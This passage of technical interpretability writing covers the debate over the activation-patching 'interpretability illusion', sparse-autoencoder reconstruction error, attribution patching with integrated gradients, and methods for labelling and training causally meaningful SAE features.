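The direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ mixes the disconnected and dormant units. With an input of 1, the hidden vector is $(1,0,1)$. With an input of 5, it is $(5,0,5)$. Patching along $v$ from the second into the first adds $(2,2,0)$ and gives $(3,2,1)$, so the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, yet the network never normally uses the second unit. The patch has this effect because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along $v$ transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit, which changes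 the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-small on the task of naming the recipient. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer to swap the order of the two names. These activations have 3,072 entries, which the layer compresses to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Patching along the direction cut the margin between the names by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed a similar check, with the cut falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They consider residual-stream patches less prone to the illusion.

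Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as facts about distributed representations. They point out that the diagnostic also flags the toy network's third unit, the supposedly genuine direction, as illusory. The output depends on $h$ only through the direction $(0,2,1)$, and the part of $(0,0,1)$ along it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

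That figure depends on scaling. If we rescale the part to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output becomes 5 and the apparent illusion disappears, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make it larger. Rescaling also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so the diagnostic can't distinguish the two in the toy network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in that network because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. They argue that it is meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

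The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues see the 46.7% cut as a failure to find anything, because it changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. They note that a fall in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a cut of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to such a task, and that three components with this effect would together change the answer.

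Dormant directions should be less of a problem for SAE atoms than for directions trained to change the output. A dormant direction hardly varies on normal inputs, so learning it would barely improve an SAE's reconstruction. Training for an effect rewards any direction that produces it, including a dormant one. In Liu and Chen's "he" or "she" task, when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of the trained directions' successes ran mainly through those pathways.

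### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so each activation vector also has an error term:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

If a researcher runs the model on $\hat{x}$ with one feature removed and compares the result with a normal run, the difference also includes the effect of losing the reconstruction error $\epsilon$. Subtracting $z_j u_j$ from $x$, as in the formula above, keeps $\epsilon$ in place, so the difference comes only from removing the feature.

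The error can also contain part of the concept. The share of the concept's signal that no feature carries is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c\cdot\epsilon \mid \text{present}] - \mathbb{E}[c\cdot\epsilon \mid \text{absent}]}{\mathbb{E}[c\cdot x \mid \text{present}] - \mathbb{E}[c\cdot x \mid \text{absent}]}$$

Suppose French raises the reading along $c$ by 20 in the invented model, and the SAE's reconstruction error accounts for 5 of this. Ablating every feature in the dictionary would then still leave a quarter of the signal, so a weak result may be due to the SAE rather than the model.

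*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats the error terms as separate components. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that lets a model match verbs to their subjects. Removing the residual-stream error terms from this set severely reduced the model's performance. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs reduced it less.

### Screening a whole dictionary by effect

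The five steps start from a geometric match and test its effect later. Attribution patching reverses the order by estimating the effect of every feature at once. For a feature whose activation changes from $z_j$ to $z_j'$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\Delta M} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j}\,(z_j' - z_j)$$

For a pair of inputs, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. Screening 16,384 features on 100 pairs therefore takes 300 passes, while patching them individually would take about 1.6 million.

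Like any first-order estimate, this can fail for large changes. Suppose the output is $\min(z, 1)$ and a feature has an activation of 2. The gradient there is 0, so the estimate is 0, but ablating the feature lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

$$\widehat{\Delta M} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\frac{i}{N}z_j + (1-\frac{i}{N})z_j'}\right)(z_j' - z_j)$$

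With $N = 10$, the gradient is 1 at half the points, so the estimate is $0.5 \times (0-2) = -1$, which is correct. Marks and colleagues found simple attribution accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects. They used integrated gradients with ten points instead, which takes more computation.

Their search found that about 100 components explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Explaining half of the performance with individual neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favours the SAEs somewhat, because one SAE error term can carry far more information than one neuron. Screening also considers features one at a time. In the invented example, it would estimate the joint effect of the four French features at 0.35, while the actual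 effect is 1.90.

### Labels from weights and outputs

Researchers can also include a feature's effect in its label. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) use the logit lens to find which tokens an atom promotes, then use those tokens to improve descriptions written by a language model. They also tried comparing features with the input embeddings but dropped this because it gave worse scores. The method requires one matrix multiplication for the whole dictionary and at least one language-model call per description.

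*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* does without both the language model and the text. It describes each feature by two lists of token scores:

$$\ell_{\text{read}} = W_E\,w_j \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{write}} = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(u_j)$$

Here $W_E$ contains the input embeddings, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The read scores indicate which tokens should activate the feature, and the write scores indicate which tokens it should promote. For 16,384 features in Gemma-2-2B, each set of scores takes about ten trillion multiplications, which is little work for a modern GPU.

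About a quarter of features in two Gemma-2 models had write scores concentrated on related tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, clear read scores were common in early layers and clear write scores in late ones, so using only the read list or only the write list would miss many features. As described earlier, ablating features with concentrated write scores in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B shifted the whole output distribution. It also changed the logit of each feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The test used the text that activated each feature most, so typical effects are probably smaller.

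Weights can also reveal effects that no list of tokens would show, since a feature that directs attention may matter a great deal without promoting any recognisable word. The paper computed how each atom would influence the next layer's attention and selected features that should strongly affect which positions a token attends to. Ablating them changed the predicted attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating comparable features.

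### Training SAEs to find causal features

The most ambitious approach changes the SAE's training. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars, then trained SAEs on their activations. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one feature fired exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. But setting it to a high value, a low value or zero never changed how many expressions the model wrote. Changing a feature that fired only on adjectives in a simplified English also had almost no effect.

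They then added a third term to the usual training loss. Let $g$ be the function from SAE activations to logits, through the decoder and the rest of the model. For two similar tokens in the same sequence with activations $z$ and $z'$, and a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the new term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = \Big\|\,g\big(\lambda z + (1-\lambda) z'\big) - \big(\lambda\, g(z) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z')\big)\Big\|^2$$

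apart from a constant factor. It rewards features for which a partial change in activation produces a proportional change in the output. With this term, the adjective feature affected the next word as the grammar predicts, and features for verbs and adverbs had predictable effects too. Strong interventions still made much of the output ungrammatical.

The term favours features whose effects are nearly linear, which excludes much of what the model computes. In the simplified English, only nouns can follow an adjective, so the model can predict the next word class without using earlier words. What can follow a noun depends on the noun's role in the sentence, which the model needs attention to determine, and the method found no noun feature. It also found no features in the bracket and arithmetic languages, where the model has to keep count. Training also takes more compute, because each step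 must run the later layers on both tokens and on their mixture, whereas an ordinary SAE can train on stored activations without running the model.
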